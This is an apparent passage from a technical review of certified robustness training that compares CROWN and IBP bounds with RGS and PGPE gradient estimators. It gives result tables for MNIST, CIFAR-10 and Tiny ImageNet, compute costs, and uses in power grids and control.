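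On the MNIST network with 5,200 weights, adding noise to the weights with RGS raised certified accuracy by 2.0 points for the CROWN-IBP bound and 1.8 for CROWN, but lowered it for IBP from 91.23% to 90.46%. The benefit therefore seems specific to the relaxations with rougher losses, at least in this one setting. A more general effect of the noise, such as steering training towards weights that tolerate small changes, would probably have helped IBP too.

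This pattern supports the explanations based on smoothness and sensitivity more than the one based on jumps. RGS barely changes how the optimiser handles jumps, yet it gives roughly the same improvement as PGPE on the larger MNIST network and a bigger one on CIFAR-10. PGPE was better only on the network with 1,100 weights, where it reached 85.00% and RGS 82.66%. PGPE explores a larger share of the possible directions in a small network than in a large one, so this result may reflect its efficiency as much as its ability to cross jumps.

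### Why large radii remain difficult

At large radii, RGS does not bring CROWN up to the level of IBP. Balauca and colleagues trained five-layer networks and also tried starting CROWN with RGS from a network already trained with IBP:

| Training | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 87.71% | 29.12% |
| MTL-IBP | 88.68% | 29.62% |
| CROWN with RGS | 87.04% | 25.25% |
| CROWN with RGS, starting from IBP weights | 88.69% | 29.25% |

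Starting CROWN training from IBP-trained weights removes most of the deficit, so good weights for CROWN exist near those that IBP finds. CROWN training did not reach them from the usual starting point, even with RGS. When it starts from the IBP network, CROWN training improves that network by 1.0 point on MNIST and 0.1 on CIFAR-10, but these runs trained for longer than the IBP runs, and a fair test would give IBP the same extra epochs. CROWN-IBP, which also helps at large radii, uses the two kinds of bound in the opposite order.

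Balauca and colleagues suggest that networks need stronger regularisation at large radii than CROWN provides. They reason that a larger box makes many more ReLUs unstable, so certification becomes exponentially harder. This reverses the old conjecture that tight relaxations over-regularise, and is consistent with the finding that the best networks at 8/255 have a propagation tightness close to 1.

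However, the finished CIFAR-10 network was not hard to certify. An attack left 25.93% of the images correctly classified, and MN-BaB certified 25.25%, so fewer than 1% were robust but uncertified. The IBP network withstood attacks on 29.14%. The network trained with CROWN and RGS was therefore less robust, and a better verifier could not close the gap. Stronger regularisation might still help during training, because the loss uses CROWN's bound, which can be much looser than MN-BaB's.

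### Cost and network size

CROWN takes too much compute to use on the seven-layer networks that give the best results in this field, with or without RGS. For the CIFAR-10 network with 281,000 weights, RGS took 2.2 GPU hours per epoch, or about 350 hours for the full 160 epochs. On the same type of GPU, IBP took one hour for the whole run and MTL-IBP took a little over three. PGPE would have needed about 48 hours per epoch.

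A comparison on equal networks therefore favours CROWN more than a comparison on equal computing time would. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN with RGS beats MTL-IBP by 3.0 points on the network with 1.25 million weights, but MTL-IBP gains 6.9 points when it moves to the seven-layer network with 17.2 million weights.

Recent work trains with CROWN bounds outside image classification. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) adds them to the training loss of networks that predict how to run an electricity grid, to penalise the worst violations of the grid's limits. It trains with plain CROWN because optimising the slopes would take too long, and uses the tighter methods only for verification after training.

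*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) applies similar training to controllers, whose guarantees must hold over a large region of states. It divides the region into smaller boxes and minimises a loss based on each box's bound. If training cannot make a box's bound positive, the algorithm splits that box again. For a quadrotor, the resulting model took a fifth as long to verify as one trained on counterexamples.

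Splitting may also avoid the conditions under which tight relaxations train badly, because it makes each box smaller. A quadrotor has few enough state variables for splitting to work, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, and halving the box along each would produce 2³⁰⁷² smaller boxes.

### The best current results

In image classification, the leading methods for ReLU networks combine IBP with attacks. De Palma's 2026 experiments use CC-IBP, which computes the loss from a weighted average of the margins under attack and their IBP lower bounds. CC-Dist adds the adversarially trained teacher described in the previous section. The table gives averages over six runs on seven-layer networks.

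| Dataset, radius | CC-IBP, clean | CC-IBP, certified | CC-Dist, clean | CC-Dist, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83% | 63.51% | 81.59% | 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13% | 34.89% | 55.18% | 35.05% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31% | 26.45% | 43.86% | 27.61% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | 26.41% | 13.56% | 28.62% | 14.12% |

The best result for CROWN with RGS on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is 59.34%. This is about five points below CC-Dist, but the network has roughly a fourteenth as many weights as Balauca and colleagues' seven-layer network. On Tiny ImageNet the gap is eight points, and at 8/255 it is almost six even when CROWN starts from IBP weights. None of these figures measures how CROWN would perform on a seven-layer network. Kaulen and colleagues also found better settings for most IBP-based methods in 2026, so the results a new method must match are still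 improving.

At 8/255, more precise losses have brought little improvement even when the bounds come from IBP. Balauca and colleagues cite CTBench's finding that MTL-IBP improves on well-tuned IBP by only 0.13% at this radius. De Palma found that adding a teacher left certified accuracy roughly unchanged for all three methods he tested at this radius. He suspects that ReLU networks have a fundamental limit in this regime. The networks that do better at this radius use other architectures, which guarantee that no output changes by more than the input does.
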